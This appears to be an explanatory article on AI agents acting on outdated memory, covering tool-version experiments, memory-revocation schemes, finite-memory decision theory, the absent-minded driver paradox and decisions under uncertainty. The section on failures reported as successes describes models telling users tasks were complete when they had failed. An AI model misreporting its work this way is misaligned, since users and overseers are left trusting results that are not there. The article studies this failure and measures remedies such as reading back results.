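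Many of the outdated statements matched what the models had learned in training, which gave those statements an advantage. The models answered every question correctly when they saw only the new statement, so they could set their training aside. When the old statement was also present, it supported the same answer as the training. Favoring that answer could be sensible outside a test, since a lone claim that Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* is more likely to be a mistake than a correction. Repeating the experiment with invented names would show how much of the effect comes from the outdated statement alone.

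### Tools that change without notice

An agent's knowledge of its own tools can also become outdated. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, requests to one version of the calendar list the people invited under "attendees", while requests to the other list them under "guests". If an agent used the wrong name, the calendar stored the event without participants and sent the same reply as for a correct request.

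Real services can behave like this. Xu and colleagues found that priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces to the to-do service Todoist and the lowest in others. They also cite tests in which four of five commercial services ignored an unrecognised field and gave no error.

Six models took part: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash. In two of the three conditions, each model successfully completed a task and then received a similar one. The service either stayed on the same version, so the model's experience was still valid, or switched to the other version without notice. In the third condition, the model had no earlier task. The models could always search the current documentation, but in some runs it was incomplete. For instance, it listed priorities from 1 to 4 without indicating whether 1 or 4 was the highest. The user had explained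 the missing detail in the earlier task but did not repeat it.

| Documentation and change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete; the meaning of a number changed | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete; the meaning of a number changed | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Complete; the new field or value appeared only there | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete; the new field or value also appeared in the tool's description | 100% | 100% | 49% |

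With incomplete documentation, models without experience mostly had to guess. They were always right when January was month 1, and right 40% of the time when January was month 0. Experience replaced the guess with knowledge, which was worth 37 percentage points when it was valid and cost 40 when it was not. If a fraction r of an agent's tools have changed since it last used them, relying on experience beats having none as long as

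1.00(1 − r) + 0.23r > 0.63

which holds if r is below about 0.48. In the last two rows, models without experience already succeeded every time, so experience could only lower their success rate, although it can still save the time of looking things up.

The last row is the most surprising because the new field name was in the models' context. In one run, GLM noticed that the tool's description no longer listed the field it had used before, but it used that field anyway, reasoning that "The tool accepted duration_minutes before."

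### Failures reported as successes

With complete documentation, the models with outdated experience failed 348 times and told the user that the task was done in 347 of those cases. With incomplete documentation, they told the user this in 405 of 438 failures. The models relied on the service's reply that it had accepted the request, but the service sent the same reply whether or not it had stored the right thing.

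The models seldom used either of the two available sources of evidence. One was the documentation. When a number's meaning had changed and the documentation explained this, the models in 70% of runs without experience searched the documentation before making a change. With experience, valid or outdated, they did so in no more than 6% of runs in any condition. They referred to the earlier task in their written reasoning about equally often with valid and outdated experience, so nothing in that reasoning suggests they could tell the two apart.

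The other was the stored result, which the models could read back after making a change. When the tool's description listed the new field or value, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old one and then read back the result corrected the error. Of the 184 that did not read it back, 183 failed. Qwen3.8-Flash always read back its work and succeeded every time in these tests, while MiniMax-M3 never did and succeeded 5% of the time. Most of the difference between models therefore came from whether they checked their work, not from how well they remembered.

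More outdated experience lowered the success rate, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. Ten successes with the old version are poor evidence that it has stayed the same, though they are good evidence that the agent understood it.

The effect of outdated memory also depended on its form. Xu and colleagues gave the models tasks that relied on information from the earlier task, such as who was on a review panel, and compared success rates with valid and outdated experience. The difference was 53 points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, 30 when the model had saved a script, 27 when it had written a note and 20 when it retrieved parts of a note. Models with notes searched the documentation more often, in 24% to 34% of runs compared with 2%. Xu and colleagues did not test why, but a note may contain less to copy than a full record of a successful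 request.

### Which remedies worked

Xu and colleagues tried several additions for models whose conversation contained outdated experience. The number of model calls the agent made is a rough measure of cost. When the experience was valid, a task took 2.9 calls with complete documentation and 3.1 with incomplete documentation.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
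|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| General instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| The same instruction beside the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| The documentation itself beside the request | 99% | 2.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| The service returns what it stored | 79% | 4.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
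| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

Telling the models about the update and where to find the details hardly helped. The general instruction to read the documentation made things worse. The models followed it in the earlier task, when the old version was running, but almost never in the final one, perhaps because they treated one reading as enough. In one run, GLM reasoned that it could search again but already knew the format from the previous search.

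Putting the same instruction beside the request made every run search the documentation. This solved the problem when the documentation was complete but did almost nothing when it was incomplete, because the answer was not there. The instruction also added work when nothing had changed and the agent's experience was still valid, raising the number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of text the model had to read by 40%.

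Reading back the result was the only tested remedy that helped much with both kinds of documentation, but it at least doubled the number of calls. It also works only after the agent has acted, which is early enough to correct a calendar entry but too late for a deleted database or a sent payment.

Another result suggests an approach that requires less work. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own earlier task with one they had written, in which the agent made a correct request and then read back the result. The models copied the check along with the request, and success with outdated experience rose from 46% to 88%. A memory that records how the agent confirmed its success may be safer than one that records only the successful request. The result also implies that researchers who write an agent's history for it and include a check will underestimate how badly the agent does with a history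 it produced itself.

The services were simple, and each changed in only one detail. Real updates often change several things at once, and some produce error messages that would alert the agent. All six models ran in the same basic software, and products with built-in checks may do better.

### When memory is worse than none

*Experience Rot* left the outdated memory in place and tried to change how the agent used it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, instead remove a memory once evidence builds up against it. Their system files each record under a subject, such as which tool works for a certain kind of file, and counts the later results that support or contradict it. After s supporting and f contradicting results, it estimates the chance that the record is still valid as

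(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA revokes the record when this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five results. This rule alone would be very slow, because a record with 40 successes would need 95 failures before the estimate fell below 0.3. TEPA therefore also revokes a record when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, which takes only a few failures. It keeps revoked records in an archive but no longer shows them to the agent.

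Zhou and colleagues tested this on 50 random sequences of 160 tasks. A stored record was right at first, then became wrong during a 40-task reversal.

| Memory | Success rate during the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keeps every record (append-only) | 0.21 |
| Replaces a record after a new success | 0.21 |
| None | 0.31 |
| Clears its memory after failures | 0.80 |
| Revokes contradicted records (TEPA) | 0.95 |

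A success rate of 0.95 over 40 tasks means two failures on average, roughly the number TEPA needs to detect the change. Replacing old records with new ones did not help here, because the agent stored only methods that had worked. It kept failing while it followed the old record, so it rarely found a working method to replace it with. The agent that never calls the service again gets stuck in much the same way.

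The condition for memory to be worse than none takes a few lines to derive. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability n without memory and with probability c when its memory holds only current records. The current records are then worth b = c − n. Now add an outdated record. The agent retrieves it with probability ξ and, when it does, follows it with probability η. It always fails when it follows the outdated record, and otherwise does as well as before. Its success rate is

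(1 − ξη)c = n + b − ξηc

which is lower than n when

ξηc > b

Memory therefore does more harm than good when the agent loses more by following outdated records than it gains from current ones. Zhou and colleagues give the condition as ξη > b, leaving out c because they assume the agent would always have been right if it had not followed the outdated record.

If we treat TEPA's 0.95 as the success rate with only current records, the gain over an agent with no memory is b = 0.95 − 0.31 = 0.64. Keeping the outdated records cut success from 0.95 to 0.21, a loss of 0.74, which left the agent 0.10 below the one with no memory.

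The better an agent performs without memory, the more easily memory can harm it. In another test, where users changed their preferences, an agent without memory succeeded 84% of the time during the reversal, and adding an append-only memory cut that to 14%. Even a perfect memory could have added only 16 points, so following an outdated record one time in six would have cancelled that gain.

These figures have a major limitation because all of the tests used scripted programs instead of a language model. The script determined how readily the agent followed an old record, so the results show how different kinds of memory behave with an agent scripted this way. They cannot show how often a real model would follow an outdated record, which Poikarayil's and Xu's teams measured.

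Zhou and colleagues used a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the benchmark that mentions Beaumarchais and Kyd. TEPA scored 0.89 and an append-only memory scored 0.58, but overwriting each old statement with the new one also scored 0.89. Overwriting is enough when someone states the new fact outright. TEPA's extra mechanisms help when the agent has to infer a change from its own failures.

Revocation also depends on recognising that two records are about the same thing. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted the subject labels 20% of the time, TEPA's success during the reversal fell from 0.95 to 0.78. On a much longer list of statements, TEPA answered no questions correctly, while an append-only memory scored 0.35. Both scored below 0.1 on questions that required combining several facts.

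### Keeping the agent's reasoning

Forgetting helps after the facts have changed, but an agent does better by remembering more when the rules stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out as it plays. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on it, depending on how the test software managed the model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both set-ups.

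| | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's system |
|---|---|---|
| What the model carries forward | Notes it chooses to keep | Its earlier reasoning, with compaction when the conversation gets long |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | High |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

In the standard set-up, the model had to decide what to write down before it knew what would matter. In the adapted set-up, it could build on its earlier reasoning, so it had less to work out again. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, on the games solved in both set-ups, the adapted runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

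Reasoning effort probably does not explain the gap, because the higher-scoring run used the lower setting. With reasoning effort set to none, the model still scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up. But the two set-ups differed in both retained reasoning and compaction, so the scores cannot be used to tell how much each contributed. They are therefore not evidence that compaction loses nothing, since retained reasoning may account for most of the gain.

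OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings were again retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's scores for Astra support its finding. Many news outlets, including TNW by its own admission, then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard set-up, so they credited the newer model with an improvement that came partly from its memory settings.

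## Deciding when one's own memory is known to be unreliable

An agent that knows its memory is poor can allow for this when it plans, just as an agent that knows its sensor's error rate can allow for noise. In the simplest case, the memory stores things correctly but lacks space for everything the agent has seen.

### The best use of a small memory

Suppose an agent watches endless tosses of a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. The agent must always have a guess about which it is. If it could count the heads and tails, it would almost never be wrong after a few hundred tosses. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well it can do if its memory has only m possible states. After each toss, a fixed rule, which may involve chance, determines the next memory state from the current one and the result of the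 toss.

If both possibilities are equally likely at the start, the lowest error the agent can approach in the long run is

1 / (γ^((m − 1)/2) + 1)

where γ measures how informative the observations are. Heads is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the coin favours heads, and tails is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 times as likely. Dividing the larger ratio by the smaller gives γ = 2.25, whose square root is 1.5. With two memory states the error is 1/(1.5 + 1) = 0.40, and with four it is 1/(1.5³ + 1) ≈ 0.23.

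| Memory states | Bits | Lowest long-run error | Tosses an agent that counts needs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.23 | 13 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.055 | About 60 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.002 | About 200 |

An agent with two memory states can do no better than remember the last toss. With four states, even after a million tosses, it is only about as accurate as someone who counted the results of 13.

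The proof compares how often the agent is in each memory state under the two coins. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, outline the argument. If the memory states are ranked by the ratio of these frequencies, the ratio can grow by at most a factor of γ from one to the next, because no single toss carries more evidence than that. Between the first and last it can therefore grow by at most γ^(m − 1). If the agent is wrong with probability e under either coin, this requires

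((1 − e)/e)² ≤ γ^(m − 1)

and solving for e gives the formula.

An obvious design for four memory states is to put them in a row. The agent moves up one state for heads and down one for tails, and guesses that the coin is biased toward heads when it is in the upper half. Its error is 0.31, because it spends much of its time in the middle, where it is often wrong. Hellman and Cover make the end states hard to leave. When the agent is at one end and a toss points the other way, it moves only with some small probability. If that probability is 1%, the error falls to 0.230. Smaller probabilities bring the error closer to the limit of 0.229, but at zero the agent would stay forever at whichever end it reached first.

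But the sticky design is slower. If the coin favours heads and the agent is at the tails end, the obvious design takes 8 tosses on average to reach the heads end, while the sticky one takes about 356. Stickiness helps only if the agent has a long time to settle and the coin never changes. If someone swapped the coin every hundred tosses, the sticky agent would do much worse than the other.

A small memory may not be worth using if the agent already has a strong opinion. Suppose it starts 90% sure that the coin favours heads. With two or three memory states, it can do no better than ignore every toss and guess "heads", which is wrong 10% of the time. With four states, Hellman and Cover's general formula gives an error rate of 9.9%.

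### Clocks, randomness and time

The limit assumes that the agent does not know how many tosses it has seen. Cover had earlier found that four memory states are enough to bring the error down to zero if the agent also has a clock that doesn't count towards its memory, and Koplowitz later reduced the number to three. Cover's agent stores its current guess and whether the present run of identical tosses is still unbroken. The clock determines when it looks for a run of heads, when it looks for tails, and how long the run must be. The required length grows fast enough that misleading runs eventually stop occurring, but slowly enough that genuine ones continue. Berg and colleagues leave such rules out of their survey because a clock that counts forever itself needs unlimited memory. But an agent with a trustworthy clock outside its memory can do much better than the limit suggests.

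Randomness can also replace memory. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) showed that for any memory size, there are problems where every rule of that size without randomness does little better than guessing, while a random rule with two memory states is almost always right. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) showed that for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits of memory makes up for the lack of randomness, however large the memory. The results are compatible because some problems need far more extra bits than others.

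In some problems, too little memory makes an agent slower instead of less accurate. Suppose an agent must find a hidden string of d binary digits. Each observation gives a random set of positions and whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. An agent that can store about d observations can solve for the string once it has them. Berg and colleagues report Raz's proof that an agent with less than d²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(d/25) observations. For a string of 1,000 digits, an agent with a million bits of memory needs about a thousand observations, but one with less than 40,000 bits needs more than a trillion.

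Hellman and Cover's result also extends to cases where an adversary can choose, within limits, the probabilities of the observations. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes a rule that needs at most one more memory state than the best possible rule to guarantee the same error.

### Biases that suit a small memory

Good use of a small memory can look like prejudice. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, analysed an agent that receives a series of signals about the state and then chooses between two actions. After each signal there is a fixed chance that the series ends. The agent reasons correctly about probabilities but has only a finite number of memory states. Wilson found that the best way to use them accounts for several patterns psychologists have observed in people:

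- stickiness, where beliefs barely respond to new information
- salience, where striking information gets extra weight
- confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe
- belief polarization, where two people see the same evidence and move further apart.

The sticky coin memory is a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose one agent starts in the second of four memory states and another in the third, and both see tails, heads, heads. The first agent drops to the tails end and, with 98% probability, stays there through both heads. The second drops one place and then climbs to the heads end. The same three tosses have moved them from neighbouring states to opposite ends, although both follow a rule that is nearly optimal in the long run.

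Wilson's result makes a biased response weaker evidence of bad reasoning. An observer who sees only that an agent ignored some contrary evidence cannot tell whether the agent was careless or was making the best use of a limited memory. The result does not establish that people have these biases because their memory is limited, since other causes could produce the same patterns.

To find the best rule, Wilson treats the decision as a game in which a new player controls each memory state in each period, and all the players want the same outcome. An agent in a given memory state does not know how often it has been there before, which makes it hard to say what the agent should conclude when it reconsiders its plan. Economists had debated this problem since the 1990s using a much simpler example.

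### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

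He cannot plan to leave at the second exit, because he will not know when he is there. If his rule is always to exit, he gets 0, and if it is always to continue, he gets 1. But he can also choose at random. Suppose he continues with probability p at each exit. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

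4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

on average. The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, and it is worth 4/3.

Randomness helps for the same reason it helps the corridor robot without memory escape its loop. Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof, first published by Isbell in 1957, that random choice can beat every fixed rule only if the agent may face the same decision twice without being able to tell. Hellman and Cover's agent may also do so, because it repeatedly returns to the same memory state.

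Even a poor memory would help the driver. Suppose he has a vague sense of whether he has already passed an exit, and this sense is right with probability r at each exit, independently. If he continues when he thinks he is at the first exit and leaves when he thinks he is at the second, his average payoff is r(1 + 3r). That is 1.68 if his memory is right 60% of the time, 3.33 if it is right 90% of the time, and 4 if it is perfect. This plan is better than the best plan without memory when r is above about 0.52.

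### Reconsidering on the road

The plan seems to stop being optimal as soon as the driver reaches an exit. If he follows it on nine trips and the results match the probabilities exactly, he leaves at the first exit on three trips, gets home on two, and ends up at the motel on four. Of his 15 arrivals at an exit, nine are at the first and six are at the second, so whenever he is at an exit, he should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first.

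Suppose he now considers a new probability p of continuing, to use here and at any later exit. If he is at the first exit, the new rule is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. The average is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. By this calculation the original plan is worth 1.6, and the new one is worth 1.8. But if he makes the switch at every exit, he will be continuing with probability 1/3 throughout, and that plan is worth only 1.

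A driver who continues less often also reaches the second exit less often, so his belief about which exit he is at has to change with his plan. If he continues with probability p = 1/3, he should be 75% sure that he is at the first exit, and the same calculation then gives p = 1/2 as the best choice. If he keeps revising, he settles on p = 4/9, where repeating the calculation no longer changes the answer. Judged from the bar, however, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the plan he abandoned.

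Nothing surprising happened on the road to justify the change. The driver's preferences are the same, and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because two reasonable principles conflict. One is to follow a good plan unless one's information or preferences change, and the other is to choose whatever has the best expected result given one's present belief.

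### The reply

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. As Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, and that he knows any reasoning that convinces him at one exit must also convince him at the other.

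He should therefore treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed when he decides what to do at this one. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 there. If he leaves the highway now, he gets 4 if this is the second exit and 0 if it is the first:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

If he continues and this is the first exit, he will get home with probability 1/3 and reach the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2 on average. If this is the second, he gets 1:

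0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. On this view, the earlier calculation was wrong because it changed his behaviour at both exits but kept a belief that depends on the old behaviour. If he is at the second exit, he has already chosen at the first and cannot change that choice now.

The same plan was worth 4/3 in the bar and is worth 1.6 here because the first figure is an average per trip and the second is an average per visit to an exit. On the nine trips, the driver collects 12 points, or 4/3 a trip. The six trips that reach the second exit are worth more than the three that end at the first, and each of the six counts twice among his 15 visits to an exit, which raises the average per visit to 1.6. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and colleagues make the general point that an absent-minded person's probabilities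 may change even when no new information arrives.

### What remains disputed

Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the reply is consistent but do not think it is the only reasonable view. They question why a driver who changes his mind now should assume that this reveals nothing about what he will do at the next exit, where he will be in exactly the same position. If he expects to follow the same new rule there, the only plan he would not want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. The economist Lipman, commenting on the debate, also describes this approach. He and another commentator, Binmore, give arguments for a strategy other than the one that looks best from the bar.

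The reply also depends on how the driver forms his belief. He could divide the probability of each whole trip equally among the exits on it, instead of counting visits to exits. Under the best plan, he would then be 2/3 sure that he is at the first exit. Continuing would be worth 1.67 and leaving 1.33, so he would want to change the plan even if he treated his behaviour elsewhere as fixed.

Piccione and Rubinstein found a reason to distrust that second way of forming beliefs. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone takes a road with one exit or a road with two, and at every exit a stranger offers a bet that wins $1.10 on the one-exit road and loses $1 on the other. If he divides probability by trips, he gives each road a probability of 1/2 and accepts every time. But he accepts twice on the two-exit road and so loses 45 cents a trip on average. Even so, Piccione and Rubinstein say they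 have no firm view about which belief is right.

Treating the driver as separate selves who want the same thing also has limits. In a version by Gilboa, two agents are equally likely to come to an exit first. They average 2 if one always leaves and the other always continues, but a single driver who cannot tell the exits apart cannot divide the choices this way. Checking one decision at a time can also leave a person stuck with a poor plan. Suppose someone will forget which drawer he puts his keys in, and the right-hand drawer is slightly more convenient. If he plans to put them in the left drawer and look for them there, he cannot gain by changing only where he puts them or only where he looks. Aumann and colleagues answer that an absent-minded person has to coordinate his choices before he sets out.

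The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because even Piccione and Rubinstein call it obvious that the driver should commit himself to the plan that was best in advance, if he can. The dispute is over whether a rational driver who could not bind himself would still follow that plan.

### When the environment can rewrite memory

The driver at least knows exactly how his memory fails. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) consider an agent whose environment can replace its whole memory at every step. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power and a perfect record of its actions and observations. A real agent's record is stored in the world, where other things can alter it.

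They define a history in memory as true if it meets two conditions:

- It has one entry for every step the agent has actually taken.
- Each version of the history contains the previous version unchanged, with the new entry added at the end.

Any other history is counterfeit. An agent that follows a fixed rule can sometimes detect a counterfeit by working out what it would have done at each point in the history. If an entry shows a different action, something has altered the record.

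But careful tampering can pass this test indefinitely. Suppose the environment lets the agent act normally for ten steps, deletes the last five entries, changes the last remaining observation, and then repeats this. After a thousand steps, the environment has made about a hundred alterations, and the memory holds about 500 entries. Every action in the memory is one the agent would have taken, so the agent finds nothing wrong.

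A reliable clock would expose the missing entries, but Orseau and Ring argue that it would not protect every agent. If an agent aims only to predict its observations, its behaviour eventually becomes regular enough for the environment to compute in advance. The environment can then switch between two complete false histories of the right length, such as one in which the agent always observed 0 and one in which it always observed 1. They argue that a reward-seeking agent can be deceived in the same way, because in some environments it eventually stops exploring. A knowledge-seeking agent would be harder to deceive, since it keeps trying actions whose results might distinguish between possible environments, and the environment could fool it only a limited number of times. Orseau and Ring offer arguments rather than full proofs for these three claims, and they concede a gap in the third, since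 the environment might be able to turn a true history into a consistent false one without predicting the agent's actions.

They do prove that a fixed rule can be a serious weakness. Suppose an environment gives the agent the same memory at every step. It records the agent's second action, and from then on gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent repeats that action and 1 otherwise. An agent with a fixed rule always takes the same action, because its memory never changes, so it never gets any reward. An agent that chooses between two actions at random gets 1/2 on average. With n actions the average is 1 − 1/n, although the paper gives 1/n, which is correct only for two. Choosing at random also beats any fixed rule in Singh and colleagues' example of two states that look the same.

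An agent could also take into account that its memory may be false when it plans, but it would then face the same difficulty as the driver. To judge how likely its present memory is, the agent has to know how it acted in the past, and those actions depended on the same kind of judgement. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by giving equal weight to every sequence of actions the agent could have taken. They also give more weight to earlier moments, so that the probabilities have a finite sum. Without the extra weight on earlier moments, the driver would be 2/3 sure that he was at the first exit whatever plan he followed, but for the best plan the correct figure is 0.6 if one counts visits. Orseau and Ring suggest that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

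The results show what an environment could do, and some of the environments are extremely contrived. The forger has to be designed with exact knowledge of how the agent behaves, and the proofs don't establish how often a real agent would meet one. The agents are also idealised: they have unlimited computing power, and only their memory can be changed. In a companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring drop both assumptions and let the environment compute and modify the agent itself. An agent whose program had changed could no longer check its history by working out what it would have done.

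Random behaviour weakens the same check. An agent that acts at random can avoid failure in the environment where every fixed rule fails, but it cannot prove a record false by showing that it might have acted differently. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could verify its own past.

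## How a wrong estimate becomes a wrong action

A false belief does harm only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose a robot saves 4 minutes by trying a door if it is open and loses 6 if it is closed. The robot should try the door only when the probability that it is open is above 0.6.

| Correct probability that the door is open | Robot's belief | Robot's choice | Expected loss from the false belief |
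|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.95 | Try the door | None |
| 0.58 | 0.62 | Try the door | 0.2 minutes |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | Try the door | 3 minutes |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | Go the long way | 3 minutes |

In the first row, the belief is wrong by 0.30, but the error doesn't change the decision because 0.65 and 0.95 are on the same side of the threshold. In the second row, an error of only 0.04 changes the decision, but the two routes are almost equally good that close to the threshold.

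### A limit on the loss

A short argument gives a limit on the loss for any decision. It measures the difference between the correct belief b and the agent's belief b′ by their total variation,

δ = ½ Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|

which for a yes-or-no fact is just the gap between the two probabilities. Suppose also that the values of all the actions, in all the states, lie within a range of width R. For the robot, they run from −6 to 4, so R is 10.

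Going from b to b′ moves a total probability of δ from some states to others. Moving probability from one state to another changes an action's expected value by at most R per unit moved, so no action's expected value changes by more than δR. Let a be the action that is really best and a′ the one that looks best to the agent. If V is the true expected value and V′ the agent's calculation, then

V(a) ≤ V′(a) + δR ≤ V′(a′) + δR ≤ V(a′) + 2δR

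The middle step holds because the agent rates a′ at least as highly as a. The agent therefore loses at most 2δR. The factor of 2 is needed because the agent can underrate the best action and overrate another at the same time.

The loss is often much smaller than the limit. In the third row of the table, the limit is 12 minutes and the real loss is 3. But in some decisions the loss reaches the limit. Suppose an agent wins 10 points for correctly guessing which of two boxes holds a ball. The correct probability for the left-hand box is 0.6, but the agent estimates it at just under 0.5, so it picks the right-hand box. It wins 4 points on average instead of 6, and the loss of 2 points equals the limit, 2 × 0.1 × 10.

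This limit covers one decision. If the belief is wrong by δ at every step and each step's payoff counts d times as much as the one before, the total loss can reach 2δR/(1 − d), where R is now the range of long-run values. With d = 0.9, that is ten times the limit for a single decision.

### When one outcome is catastrophic

The limit is not very reassuring if one outcome is far worse than the rest, because R is then enormous. Suppose deleting a test database saves an engineer 10 minutes, and deleting a live one destroys a million minutes of work. An agent estimates a one-in-a-million chance that the database is live, but the correct figure is one in 10,000.

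| | Agent's belief | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the database is live | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Expected saving from deleting it | 9 minutes | −90 minutes |

The two beliefs differ by only about 0.0001, yet the limit allows a loss of about 200 minutes, and the real loss is 90 minutes. To guarantee a loss below one minute, the agent's belief would have to be within about one in two million of the correct one. The agent also would not discover the error quickly through experience, because it would have a 37% chance of making 10,000 such deletions without hitting a live database.

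For rare disasters, the ratio between the two probabilities matters more than the difference. The agent here underestimates the probability by a factor of 100, so it underestimates the expected damage by the same factor. Because nobody can count on getting such small probabilities right, reducing R is often easier than reducing δ. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, which it extended to deletions made by programs after the PocketOS incident, reduces R by making the worst outcome reversible.

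### Planning on a single estimate

Many agents plan on a single estimate instead of a belief. In one important class of problems, this loses nothing.

Suppose a ship should stay on the centre line of a channel, and the cost of being off the line is the square of the distance. The ship's filter estimates that it is 20 m to the right, with a standard deviation of 10 m. If x is the estimate, P its variance and u the correction, the expected cost after the correction is

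(x + u)² + P

The uncertainty adds 100 whatever the captain does, so the best correction is 20 m to the left, the same as if the captain knew the position exactly.

The same holds over many steps if the system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control and the noise. Quadratic costs grow with the square of the error and of the control effort, so the best action depends only on the average of the belief. When the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), a Kalman filter calculates that average exactly. The agent has no reason to act just to learn more, because its actions do not affect the filter's variance. Control theorists call this the separation principle, because engineers can design the filter and the controller separately.

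The principle requires a single controller. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen constructed a two-step problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. It has two controllers with different information, and some nonlinear rules do better than every linear one.

Planning on a single estimate also fails when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. Suppose a traveller expects the drive to a station to take 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, and missing the train means a two-hour wait. A traveller who leaves 60 minutes before departure misses the train half the time. If each minute of leaving earlier counts as a minute lost, the best plan is to leave about 18 minutes earlier and miss the train about 4% of the time. The right margin depends on how uncertain the traveller is, which the single estimate does not include.

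When an object could be in either of two places, its average position can be somewhere it never is. Suppose a robot 1 m wide drives down the middle of a corridor 6 m wide. An obstacle ahead, also 1 m wide, is centred 2 m to the left or 2 m to the right of the middle, with equal probability. Its average position is the middle of the corridor. A robot that plans on the average steers 2 m to one side to avoid the middle, and hits the obstacle half the time. If it had driven straight on, it would have cleared the obstacle by 1 m in either case.

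A robot can also fail by planning only for an obstacle's most probable position. If the obstacle is on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4, a robot that treats the left as certain may keep well to the right for extra clearance, and then it collides 40% of the time.

### Jackson's drug example

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, used a medical case in which the right choice is one the doctor knows is not the best. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, traces the case's structure to the philosopher Donald Regan and retells a version by Michael Zimmerman. A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She knows drug B would partly cure him. She also knows that one of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but her evidence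 doesn't favour either as the cure.

| Choice | If A is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jill knows that either drug A or drug C is the cure, but not which. She should give drug B, even though she is certain that another drug would do more good. She can't reach this answer by any method that plans on a single estimate, because whichever drug she assumes is the cure will look best. B looks best only when she weighs both possibilities together, and it remains the best choice until she is more than 93% sure which drug is the cure.

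### Blaming a misled agent

Suppose A is in fact the cure. On what Zimmerman calls the Objective View, Jill ought to give A, because it is the best option. On the Prospective View, which he defends, she ought to give B, because it has the greatest expected value on her evidence. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give B, knowing that this is wrong on the Objective View, so Zimmerman concludes that the Objective View is false.

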